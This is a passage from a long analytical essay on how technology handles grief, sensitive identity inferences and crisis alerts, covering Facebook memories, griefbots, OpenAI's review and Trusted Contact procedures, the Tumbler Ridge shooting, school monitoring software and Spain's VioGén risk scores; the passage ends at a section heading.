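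ThinkUp, a service that analysed people's social media activity, made the same mistake. In a follow-up post, *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014), Meyer describes getting a cheerful ThinkUp report that congratulated him on his most popular link, which was to Rebecca's obituary. Many readers had blamed Facebook's programmers for being young and callous. Meyer disagreed, noting that two of the most caring people he knew had built ThinkUp. He thought both teams had designed for a happy user and hadn't planned for anyone else.

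Meyer proposed that Facebook leave photographs out of the preview until it was sure that the user wanted to see pictures from their year. Meyer also proposed asking people whether they would like a preview, and letting anyone who declined choose between "ask me later" and "never ask again".

A filter that spared Meyer by hiding painful photographs would have let down two other users. One reader of his post suggested skipping any photograph whose comments contained words like "sorry" or "condolences", and a modern language model could do this far more reliably than a word list. But another reader, whose mother had died in February, complained that her album began in the spring and wouldn't let her add the earlier months. She felt that Facebook had erased her loss. A third found that their album began and ended with pictures of their dead father. It hurt, but they posted it because it was true.

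Facebook's product manager apologised to Meyer, and its designers invited him to talk to them. In *A "Year in Review" Review*, Meyer (2015) calls the next year's version much more respectful and careful.

### Hiding people and dates

Facebook also shows people old posts on their anniversaries, in a feature called Memories, originally On This Day. By 2018 more than 90 million people used it every day, according to *All of Your Facebook Memories Are Now in One Place* (Hod, 2018). *Engineering for nostalgia* (Facebook, 2016) explains how the software chose posts for the news feed. It first removed posts the user had dismissed before and memories involving former partners or people the user had blocked. It then removed memories involving people or dates the user had asked not to see. A machine-learning model ranked only what was left, so a user's explicit choice overrode the model's ranking.

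*Facebook memories* (Konrad, 2017) gives the best reason why filters can't replace such choices. Konrad, a researcher at Facebook, found that happy memories can turn painful. A post about starting a new job may be full of congratulations, but it reads differently once the person has left. The post hasn't changed, so software can't detect the difference by examining it more closely.

Konrad also found that people were more likely to share memories containing words like "miss". Konrad's example was "miss your face", but mourners also write "I miss you", so software that learned from what people share might favour posts about the dead.

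The current controls work but have gaps. On Facebook, users can hide specific people or dates and set memory notifications to "none". AARP, the American organisation for older people, says this setting stops memories altogether, but The Next Web (2020) warned that they might still appear.

Google's *Find & manage your featured memories* describes two settings for a face in Google Photos. "Show less" stops memories about that person, but the person can still appear in group pictures. "Blocked" is meant to remove those pictures too. Both settings apply only to the row of featured memories at the top of the app. Google warns that hiding a face may not work in every photo and suggests hiding dates as well.

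A user's choice to hide someone's photographs still depends on a classifier recognising that person's face. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* describes how Google Photos asks people whether two pictures show the same person. A widow who wants a rest from her husband's photographs may first have to look at several of them and identify him.

Hiding one person doesn't hide everything connected with them. For their 2019 paper *"Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?"*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 people about upsetting reminders of former partners. Participants saw reminders through mutual friends, group photographs and friend suggestions, sometimes after they had blocked the former partner.

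### Accounts of the dead

Since 2015, Facebook users have been able to name a legacy contact, a friend or relative who looks after their account after they die. The contact can change the profile picture and moderate tributes, but can't read private messages. Users can instead ask Facebook to delete the account after their death.

Other decisions fall to the survivors. Sandberg (2019), in *Making It Easier to Honor a Loved One on Facebook*, announced that only friends and family could ask Facebook to turn a profile into a memorial. Users had said this felt like a big step that not everyone was ready to take immediately. Until they make the request, Facebook uses software to try to keep the dead person out of birthday reminders and suggestions for event guests.

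This is a sensible division of work. If the software wrongly guesses that someone has died, a living person gets fewer birthday messages. Publicly announcing a death is far more serious, so someone who knows about the death has to request it. In November 2016, a fault at Facebook briefly put memorial notices on the profiles of living people, including that of the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. But "friends and family" is a large group, and the first person to send a request may not be the one who was closest or the one who is ready.

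### Advertising after a pregnancy loss

Hayley Dawe, from Staffordshire, lost twins early in pregnancy and went to online forums for support. Facebook showed her advertisements for maternity wear, pregnancy pillows and tracking apps, four of them in just over 20 seconds of scrolling. The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* reports that she looked for a way to refuse them and found that she could ask Meta, Facebook's owner, for fewer advertisements about wrestling, chocolate or board games, but not about pregnancy. She marked some of the pregnancy advertisements as spam, but they were still appearing three weeks later.

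Meta let users ask to "See less" of the topic "parenting". Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested this option in *Why am I Still Seeing This*. They recruited 110 parents of young children for this topic and 91 people interested in fitness and dieting for another, body weight control. They asked a random half of each group to mark the topic "See less", and collected the advertisements everyone saw in three rounds about a week apart. Participants who saw no relevant advertisements visited relevant companies' websites, much as a bereaved woman might keep reading about pregnancy.

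Choosing "See less" did not significantly reduce advertisements on either topic. It was also less effective for some people whose age and gender made them likely targets. For parenting, the researchers defined these as women aged 25 to 45, a group that includes most women who lose a pregnancy. Only 74 people used "See less", so the study could have missed a modest effect, but someone who uses it to stop seeing advertisements for prams expects a larger one.

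Castleman and Korolova suspect that the "See less" control was designed for an older way of targeting advertisements. Advertisers once chose an audience by labels such as "interested in parenting", and "See less" removed the label. Meta's newer software finds likely customers from their behaviour and from people who resemble them, so there may be no label to remove. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

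Google has let people limit pregnancy and parenting ads since 2022, as 9to5Google reported in *Google now lets you limit gambling, dating, pregnancy, and other sensitive ads* (2022). But Google allows these ads by default, applies the limit only while people are signed in, and warns that searches can still bring up ads on a topic they have limited.

Users can refuse targeted advertising completely, but this is rare. Tanya O'Carroll sued Meta, and in March 2025 it agreed to stop using her personal data to target advertisements. She and her lawyers believe she is the only one of Facebook's 50 million British users with this arrangement. Later that year Meta announced an ad-free subscription in Britain, from £2.99 a month. Dawe and another bereaved woman told the BBC that they shouldn't have to pay to avoid being hurt.

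### Stating an identity or having software guess it

O'Carroll first saw baby advertisements in 2017, before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. They unnerved her because the software's inference was correct. People sometimes need to keep a true fact private as well as correct a false one, and a more accurate classifier makes it harder to keep facts private.

When software guesses wrongly, some groups suffer far more than others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same companies' classifiers after the results became public. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) used 2,450 Instagram portraits whose owners had stated their gender in a hashtag.

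Guessing gender from behaviour or names has similar problems. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked 109 Twitter users what gender the site had assigned them (*Gendering algorithms in social media*, 2021). VanHelene and colleagues tested two commercial services on the names of nearly 33,000 clinical trial authors (*Inferring gender from first names*, 2024).

| Evidence used | Group with few errors | Group with many errors | Source |
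|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men: 0–0.8% | Darker-skinned women: 21–35% | Buolamwini and Gebru |
| Faces, retest published in 2019 | Not shown | Darker-skinned women: 1.5–17% | Raji and Buolamwini |
| Faces, 2019 | Women who aren't transgender: 1.7% | Transgender men: up to 38%; non-binary people: 100% | Scheuerman and colleagues |
| Behaviour on Twitter, 2021 | Straight men: 8% | Gay men: 25% | Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues |
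| First names, 2024 | German authors: under 2% | Chinese, South Korean, Singaporean and Taiwanese authors: over 18% | VanHelene and colleagues |

The first two rows show how quickly companies can reduce some errors once somebody measures them. Newer models have probably reduced others. But the 100% error rate for non-binary people came from the design, because the services could return only "male" or "female". Adding a third option wouldn't solve the problem, since a face doesn't show how someone identifies. A human reviewer looking at the same photograph would have to guess too, and labellers' identities can affect their answers.

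Transgender people have more reason than most to object to a system inferring their gender. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 of them for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018) and found overwhelmingly negative attitudes to automatic gender recognition. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw tools that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces.

Asking people is more accurate than guessing, and it lets them decline to answer. A good form makes the question optional, accepts an answer in the person's own words and lets them change it later without proving anything. The rest of the system must then use that answer. Facebook began offering dozens of gender terms in 2014, but Bivens (2017) found in *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed* that the site's underlying software still converted some of these answers into male or female.

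Often a service needn't ask at all. The bank that calls a customer "sir" could greet her by name, or just say "good morning".

Guessing someone's identity is easier to defend when nobody is treated differently because of the guess. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated borrowers' ethnicity from surnames and addresses to check whether lenders discriminate, because the law generally bars lenders from asking borrowers about it, except for mortgages. Errors still matter, but they don't cause a lender to insult or reject anyone. Asking people to describe themselves also works badly when they gain by lying, as with age limits. Neither exception applies to how an automated phone line greets a caller.

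### Chatbots that imitate the dead

A mourner can now give a chatbot a dead person's messages and have it reply in that person's style. Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots for *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023). About half used one to imitate the person they had lost, and the others mainly wanted a companion.

Several participants found the chatbot's imitation of the dead person helpful. One woman used it late at night, when she was alone, and said it could answer like her father in a way her friends and relatives couldn't. A man who had never been close to his father used it to have the conversation they had missed, and found it "strangely therapeutic". Participants stressed that they knew the chatbot wasn't the dead person.

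The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through chatbot forums, where satisfied users are easier to find. The participants also used chatbots that predated ChatGPT, and one complained that his couldn't remember what he had said two sentences earlier. A current model can hold a long conversation and copy a voice, which might make it more comforting but also harder to keep at a distance.

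Another participant, who had simulated his dead fiancée eight years after losing her, warned that in the first stages of grief you are "not in your right mindset" and might use a chatbot in ways that harm you. His experience doesn't prove him right, but it suggests that a company shouldn't advertise an imitation of a dead person to someone in the week of the funeral.

The mourner's consent doesn't cover the person being imitated, who can no longer give or refuse theirs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation excludes the dead and lets each member country make its own rules for their data. *Dying, Death, and the Afterlife in Human-Computer Interaction* (Albers, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 107 papers on technology for death and grief. It found that designers had paid more attention to the bereaved than to the dying, which is unfortunate because the dying can still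 say what they want.

Even clear permission from the dead person isn't enough to justify a chatbot that imitates them. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) imagine a parent who secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a chatbot of themselves. After the funeral, one of the parent's adult children gets a stream of unwanted messages in the parent's voice. The other talks to the chatbot, eventually finds this exhausting, but can't cancel the contract. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska conclude that the chatbot should have consent from both the person whose data it uses and the people who will talk to it.

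Requiring a dead person's permission seems right for anything a company sells or publishes. It may be too strict for a daughter who privately gives a chatbot the messages her father sent her. This is close to writing him a letter, which grief therapists have long recommended, and few people would say she needs his permission for that. The case changes if she uses his letters to somebody else, shares the chatbot with relatives or publicly attributes new opinions to him. Her brother shouldn't be able to forbid her private conversations, but he should be able to refuse any contact from the chatbot.

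Children need an adult to decide with them. One mourner, a software engineer, let his daughters talk to a simulation of the grandfather they had never met. He sat with them and explained when it couldn't answer their questions.

### When choosing is hard

A control helps only people who find it and turn it on. Meyer called the menu for hiding the Year in Review advertisement "practically insider knowledge", and ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does nothing for users who haven't set it up.

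Choosing can itself be painful. Cook, Caldwell and Richards (2026), in *Integrating an ethic of care into the design of digital bereavement services*, showed nine bereaved people versions of a website that would direct them to suitable support. Several disliked how it asked about their preferences. One objected to the word "like", saying "I'm not placing an order". Another imagined an official behind a desk telling him to make up his mind. The page title "My grief" made a third feel worse.

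Participants also worried that their answers would soon be out of date, and research on grief supports them. Albers and colleagues describe the dual process model, in which healthy mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with a changed life. Someone may want to see every photograph one day and none the next. A service should therefore treat any answer as temporary and make it easy to reverse. It should offer to hide photographs rather than delete them, because a person who deletes them in the first month can't recover them later.

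People in acute distress may also miss the options in front of them. When Cook and colleagues tested the later version with six people, only one noticed the emergency link on the opening page. Choosing in advance, while well, can help, but a person in immediate danger may need someone else to act.

One person's choice can affect others. Doyle, Brahm and Brubaker (2024), in *I hate you. I love you. I’m sorry. I miss you*, studied letters to the dead on a Reddit forum for people bereaved by suicide. Some were furious or described the death in distressing detail. At a funeral, relatives might have silenced these writers, but on the forum other members replied with support and stories of their own. But such a letter could harm a reader who wasn't prepared for it. Doyle and colleagues suggest separate spaces for different kinds of grief, which would let writers be honest and readers choose what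 they see.

### Opt-in, opt-out or a question

A service can leave a feature off until people turn it on (opt-in), leave it on until they turn it off (opt-out), or ask them before it does anything. The default makes a large difference. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when there was no default. The fact that few people change a default is therefore poor evidence that they are happy with it.

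In an example with invented numbers, a photo album has 1,000 users, of whom 900 would enjoy it and 100 would be hurt by it. One in ten users ever finds the settings, and four in five answer a question when asked.

| Design | People who enjoy the album | People it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 900 | 90 |
| Opt-in | 90 | 0 |
| Question, with no answer treated as yes | 900 | 20 |
| Question, with no answer treated as no | 720 | 0 |

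If the system treats silence as a refusal, 180 people miss a pleasant album and 20 people avoid a painful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the album would hurt those 20, but anyone who misses out can still open their own photographs.

The table leaves out two problems. First, the service puts the question to all 100 people who might not want a reminder, so the wording should be as neutral as possible. "Would you like to see an album of your year?" is much gentler than "Would you like to see photographs of Rebecca?" Second, some people who say yes will lose someone later, so asking once when they open an account isn't enough. The service should ask again before each new kind of album, unless the person has said "never".

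Asking people too many questions can itself be a burden. In 2019 the British florist Bloom & Wild asked customers whether they would rather not get emails about Mother's Day, and almost 18,000 opted out. Other companies copied the idea. A woman whose mother has died may now get a dozen opt-out emails every spring, each reminding her of Mother's Day. A single setting that covered every company would be kinder, but nobody can currently offer one.

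Timing is also difficult within a single visit. Cook and colleagues asked visitors late in the process what kind of support they wanted, so that they could look around before committing. Two participants wanted the question earlier. One thought it would reassure people that they could stay within their "safe space", and the other pointed out that a late answer might make the earlier ones irrelevant. An early question with a "not sure yet" button would suit both participants and still let undecided visitors look around.

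## Who decides whether to alert a family or the police?

A person in immediate danger may be unable to answer questions, and a person planning to hurt someone has good reason to lie. The company running the chatbot then has to decide whether to tell anyone else, and the effects of staying silent can be as irreversible as those of sending an alert.

### From a flag to an alert

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. As OpenAI described it in April 2026, a case of possible violence can go through four stages:

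1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, language models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and software that recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, finds a violation or passes it on.
3. In the few cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
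4. OpenAI bans the user, notifies the police, or does both. The user can appeal against a ban.

Most bans for violence stay between OpenAI and the user.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It may instead alert a parent or a friend the user has chosen.

| Who may be in danger | Whom OpenAI may alert | What has to happen first |
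|---|---|---|
| Other people | The police | Staff judge the risk imminent and credible |
| A teenage user | A parent | Parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and reviewers see signs of acute distress |
| An adult user with a Trusted Contact | That contact | The contact has accepted the role, and reviewers see a serious concern |
| An adult user without one | Nobody | ChatGPT can only suggest helplines, emergency services or a person to talk to |

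The threshold for alerting parents is much lower than the threshold for alerting the police. When OpenAI introduced parental alerts, it accepted that some would be false and said that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. That fits the rule of setting thresholds by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases, since a false alert to a parent usually does less harm than an unnecessary police visit. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. But some teenagers are distressed because of a parent, and they can't choose someone else to receive the alert. In September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services if a life was at risk and no parent answered.

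### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets adults choose who may be alerted about them. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app.

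A reviewer must approve each message before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. Although an hour is quick for a company with more than a billion users, it is slow for somebody in acute danger. At Cerebral, the telehealth company with the crisis queue, the median wait for a specialist was 8 to 13 minutes. However, OpenAI tells the user about the possible alert straight away, so the user can phone the friend before the review is finished.

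The message gives only the general reason and a link to advice on how to check in, without a transcript or details of the chat. This protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to sign up, but the friend can't tell whether the user is having a bad evening or planning self-harm. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, because the friend can call and ask, and may already know about a divorce or lost job that a reviewer could only guess at.

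NPR's reporter had never received a prompt to set up the feature, and a producer who opened a new account in September 2026 saw no mention of it. When the producer asked the chatbot about it by voice, it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that adoption had been good but gave no figures. The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

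The clinicians NPR consulted had mixed views. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. People who had lived with suicidal thoughts told her and her colleagues in focus groups that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly.

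Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was more doubtful. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so someone who has never told anyone may ignore a chatbot's suggestion to name a friend. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to burden anyone was also the most common reason for confiding in AI. Lockman added that a trained professional helps a patient choose the right contact, which a settings page can't do. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect someone with human support.

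A question at sign-up, like the emergency contact on a doctor's form, would meet Wilcox's point at almost no cost. It wouldn't meet Lockman's.

### Tumbler Ridge

No such arrangement exists for a user who may hurt other people. OpenAI can ban the user, call the police, or do both, and the best-known case was about that choice.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, wounded more than two dozen others, and died by suicide. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

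Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The following details come mainly from a letter to Canada's AI minister by O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police, because staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time.

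After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had got around her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. The company then gave the details to the police.

O’Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never state the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

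O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be after the ban but before the attack. She didn't say when the new criteria took effect, or whether anyone applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Rechecking old cases in which staff had considered calling the police would have taken little work and could have caught a mistake, and any company that loosens a threshold should do it.

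After the attack, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening the criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

### Who said no?

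Published accounts disagree about who made the decision. Fortune reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. The Decoder reports that employees discussed it and management decided. Israel National News reports that some employees urged the company to notify the police and its leaders declined. All three outlets were summarising the same Wall Street Journal report, so they amount to one source.

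Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), a Bloomberg report, covers complaints by teachers, students and a principal. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it to protect OpenAI's reputation, and that the decision was up to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators report to him. In the quoted reply, Kwon doesn't say who made the decision.

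British Columbia has also sued, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff and citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). A complaint described in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

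British Columbia's attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026). But in December a federal judge, Jacqueline Corley, ruled that the chat excerpts in the court papers could become public with small redactions. The chats should help show what the reviewers could have read. Finding out who overruled whom, if anyone did, will require emails and case notes.

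### Judgement, threshold or authority

The reviewers may have misjudged what they read, in which case OpenAI would need better reviewer training or more specialists. But if the plaintiffs are right that the safety team wanted to call the police, the people closest to the case recognised the danger.

The written threshold may have been wrong even if everyone applied it correctly. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same user account under its new criteria supports this. The company has some reason to prefer this explanation, since it places the fault in a rule that has already been changed. Even so, the old requirement that a threat be imminent looks hard to defend. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who foresaw it in June 2025 could have truthfully said that it wasn't imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers that night but a poor one for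 deciding whether anyone should look into the matter at all, especially when a ban closes the one account that staff know to watch.

Someone senior may also have overruled a sound recommendation. If so, OpenAI would have to let safety staff make referrals themselves, or require anyone who overrules them to record the reasons, because neither training nor a better threshold would fix the problem. A senior veto can prevent a needless police visit, but it is much harder to justify if the person who holds it is also responsible for the company's image, as the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies.

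On the public evidence, the threshold was at fault. Whether anyone misused their authority is still an open question.

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. According to plaintiffs' documents described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, the shooter had played out the attack dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT, but some novelists and gamers must have similar histories. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures in its defence, though each refusal was also a possible warning sign. How much the reviewers should have learned from the refusals depends on how many came before the June 2025 decision.

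Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 1,000 accounts like hers and one of the users goes on to kill. Referring all 1,000 means 999 needless police inquiries. If a referral would certainly prevent the attack, this is worthwhile as long as the attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless inquiry, and most people would say that eight deaths are. If a referral would prevent only one attack in ten, the attack has to be about 10,000 times as bad. The answer then depends heavily on how the police respond, because a needless visit from an armed team at night is more harmful than a quiet conversation with a local officer.

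To test the reviewers fairly, someone could mix her chats with those of similar users who harmed nobody, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which accounts they would have referred.

### What happens when alerts are easy

Before Tumbler Ridge, many people had the opposite complaint. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, and Al-Sibai described the angry reaction in Futurism, a technology news site. The critics had a point, and the best evidence for it comes from American schools.

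Thousands of school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials said it had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and one board member called the system a trade for the greater good.

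The number of alerts a district gets seems to depend largely on its settings and on what it counts. Polk County in Florida, with more than 100,000 students, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to its safety programme over four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students were the subject of an alert in a single year, and about 25% at the city's arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. The arts school's rate is presumably higher because students who write stories for class produce more text that the software flags.

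A false alarm does little harm if a counsellor handles it well. One Vancouver counsellor told the reporters that alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met. But in Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

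Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the software as intended, and that he wished staff had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under a rule like that, a teacher who knows the girl and can read the rest of the chat has little freedom to act on what they know. A zero-tolerance rule guards against the hesitation that OpenAI's critics allege, but it also stops people from correcting obvious mistakes.

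Nobody can say whether the monitoring saves lives overall. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reports that the companies say it has saved thousands, based on their own internal data. The Independent notes that no independent study has shown a measurable fall in suicide or violence. Researchers writing in Time pointed out that no study had followed up flagged students to see who was at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed, and that nobody had systematically recorded how schools and police responded. The American Academy of Pediatrics accepts that early detection could help, but warns that biased software may misjudge some groups of students and that staff may handle alerts about students of colour and LGBTQ+ students unfairly.

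A report summarised by District Administration advises schools to limit their reliance on the police and to track false positives, disciplinary action and police involvement. AI companies could do the same. A count of how many of OpenAI's police referrals led to charges, to help or to nothing would be far more informative than the total alone.

### Police at the door

Some police welfare checks save lives because an officer arrives in time to get the person to hospital. But the officers may know little about the person, who may be confused, frightened or furious to see them. The Washington Post, which began counting fatal police shootings in the United States in 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people who died. We can't judge from that figure how dangerous a typical welfare check is, because it leaves out the visits that ended peacefully.

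Forced treatment is a more common risk than a shooting. In Polk County, the nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one in seven. Some of those children may have needed urgent care, but the number doesn't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. According to the American 988 crisis line, where a trained person talks to the caller first, fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services. Its callers differ from the children in Polk County, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a conversation often makes a visit unnecessary.

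The threat of a visit also affects people who never receive one. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent cited fear of practical consequences, above all being hospitalised against their will, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were smaller or more under their control. If a chatbot company called the police at every mention of suicide, its users would probably hide such thoughts too, leaving it with fewer warnings to act on. OpenAI's policy of alerting a chosen friend rather than the police about self-harm therefore makes sense.

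The argument is weaker when other people are in danger. A user who stops describing an attack to a chatbot loses a possible source of help, but potential victims also have a claim to protection. Even then, the police needn't be the only people to call. In Denver, a clinician and a paramedic answer some emergency calls in place of the police. Dee and Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor crimes the programme targeted fell by about a third, with no detectable rise in violent crime. Those calls were low-risk, and such a team would not be sent alone to a suspected gunman. But it might suit the many people who alarm a reviewer without seeming about to act.

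Any of these responders would need to know where the user is. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked in 2025 whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives or near its own headquarters, and noted that contacting the user's local police would require the user's location. The direct contacts that O'Leary promised Canada would help with part of this problem, but only in that country.

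### Other companies and the law

Other companies' published practices vary widely. Facebook's 2017 suicide prevention system could lead to a visit from first responders, which OpenAI's 2025 policy ruled out for self-harm. Anthropic described a lighter approach in December 2025, in which a classifier triggers a banner offering crisis resources to users of its chatbot, Claude. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, introduced a weekly email in March 2025 that told parents how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but did not include the conversations. Google reserves the right to give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious injury.

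In a case Lurye describes, Snapchat's software detected a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI directly, and police arrested her at school within hours. OpenAI's critics wanted a similarly fast response at Tumbler Ridge, but the girl's lawyer said that in her case there was nothing to prevent.

American law gives companies considerable freedom to decide whether to alert someone. The Stored Communications Act generally restricts what a provider may disclose about its users' messages, but allows disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. The exception doesn't oblige the provider to warn anyone. It may also help explain why a company would include "imminent" in its threshold, although O'Leary's letter doesn't mention the Act. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*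 (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the Act when it asked Judge Corley to keep the chats sealed. How far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the courts to recognise a duty like the one therapists already have in many American states. That duty grew out of *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and then did. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty because it isn't in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

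The comparison with therapists is weak in some respects. A therapist knows the patient's name and face, has usually spent hours with them, and can ask another question before deciding. A company with a billion users can't do that for everyone, and if it faced a lawsuit for every missed attack but none for needless referrals, it would soon send the police thousands of cases like the girl in Tennessee. But in June 2025 OpenAI's staff read the conversations, discussed them and found them serious enough for a ban. A court could recognise a narrower duty that begins only when a trained reviewer has seen evidence of serious danger. That would be fairer than expecting a company to foresee every attack, though it would also give companies a reason to have fewer people review conversations.

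## What keeps human review from becoming a formality?

A duty to warn achieves little if the trained reviewer whose judgement triggers it only confirms what the software suggests. Spanish police have faced this problem with VioGén, a system they have used since July 2007 to score the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. Officers can overrule the score.

An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software weights each answer and converts the total into a risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish non-profit that had no access to the system's data, reports that the designers chose the cut-offs between levels partly to miss few women in danger and partly to suit the resources available for protection. Women at high levels get police patrols,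 and women at low levels mostly get follow-up calls. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the officer also sends the score to the prosecutors and judges who will handle the case.

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her and did so regularly. The VioGén algorithm put her at low risk, and the police accepted this rating. A judge granted her a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. He killed her seven weeks after the report. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, found that Hemid had been tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never interviewed them. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't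 do anything, it has a low risk score".

### How often officers change the score

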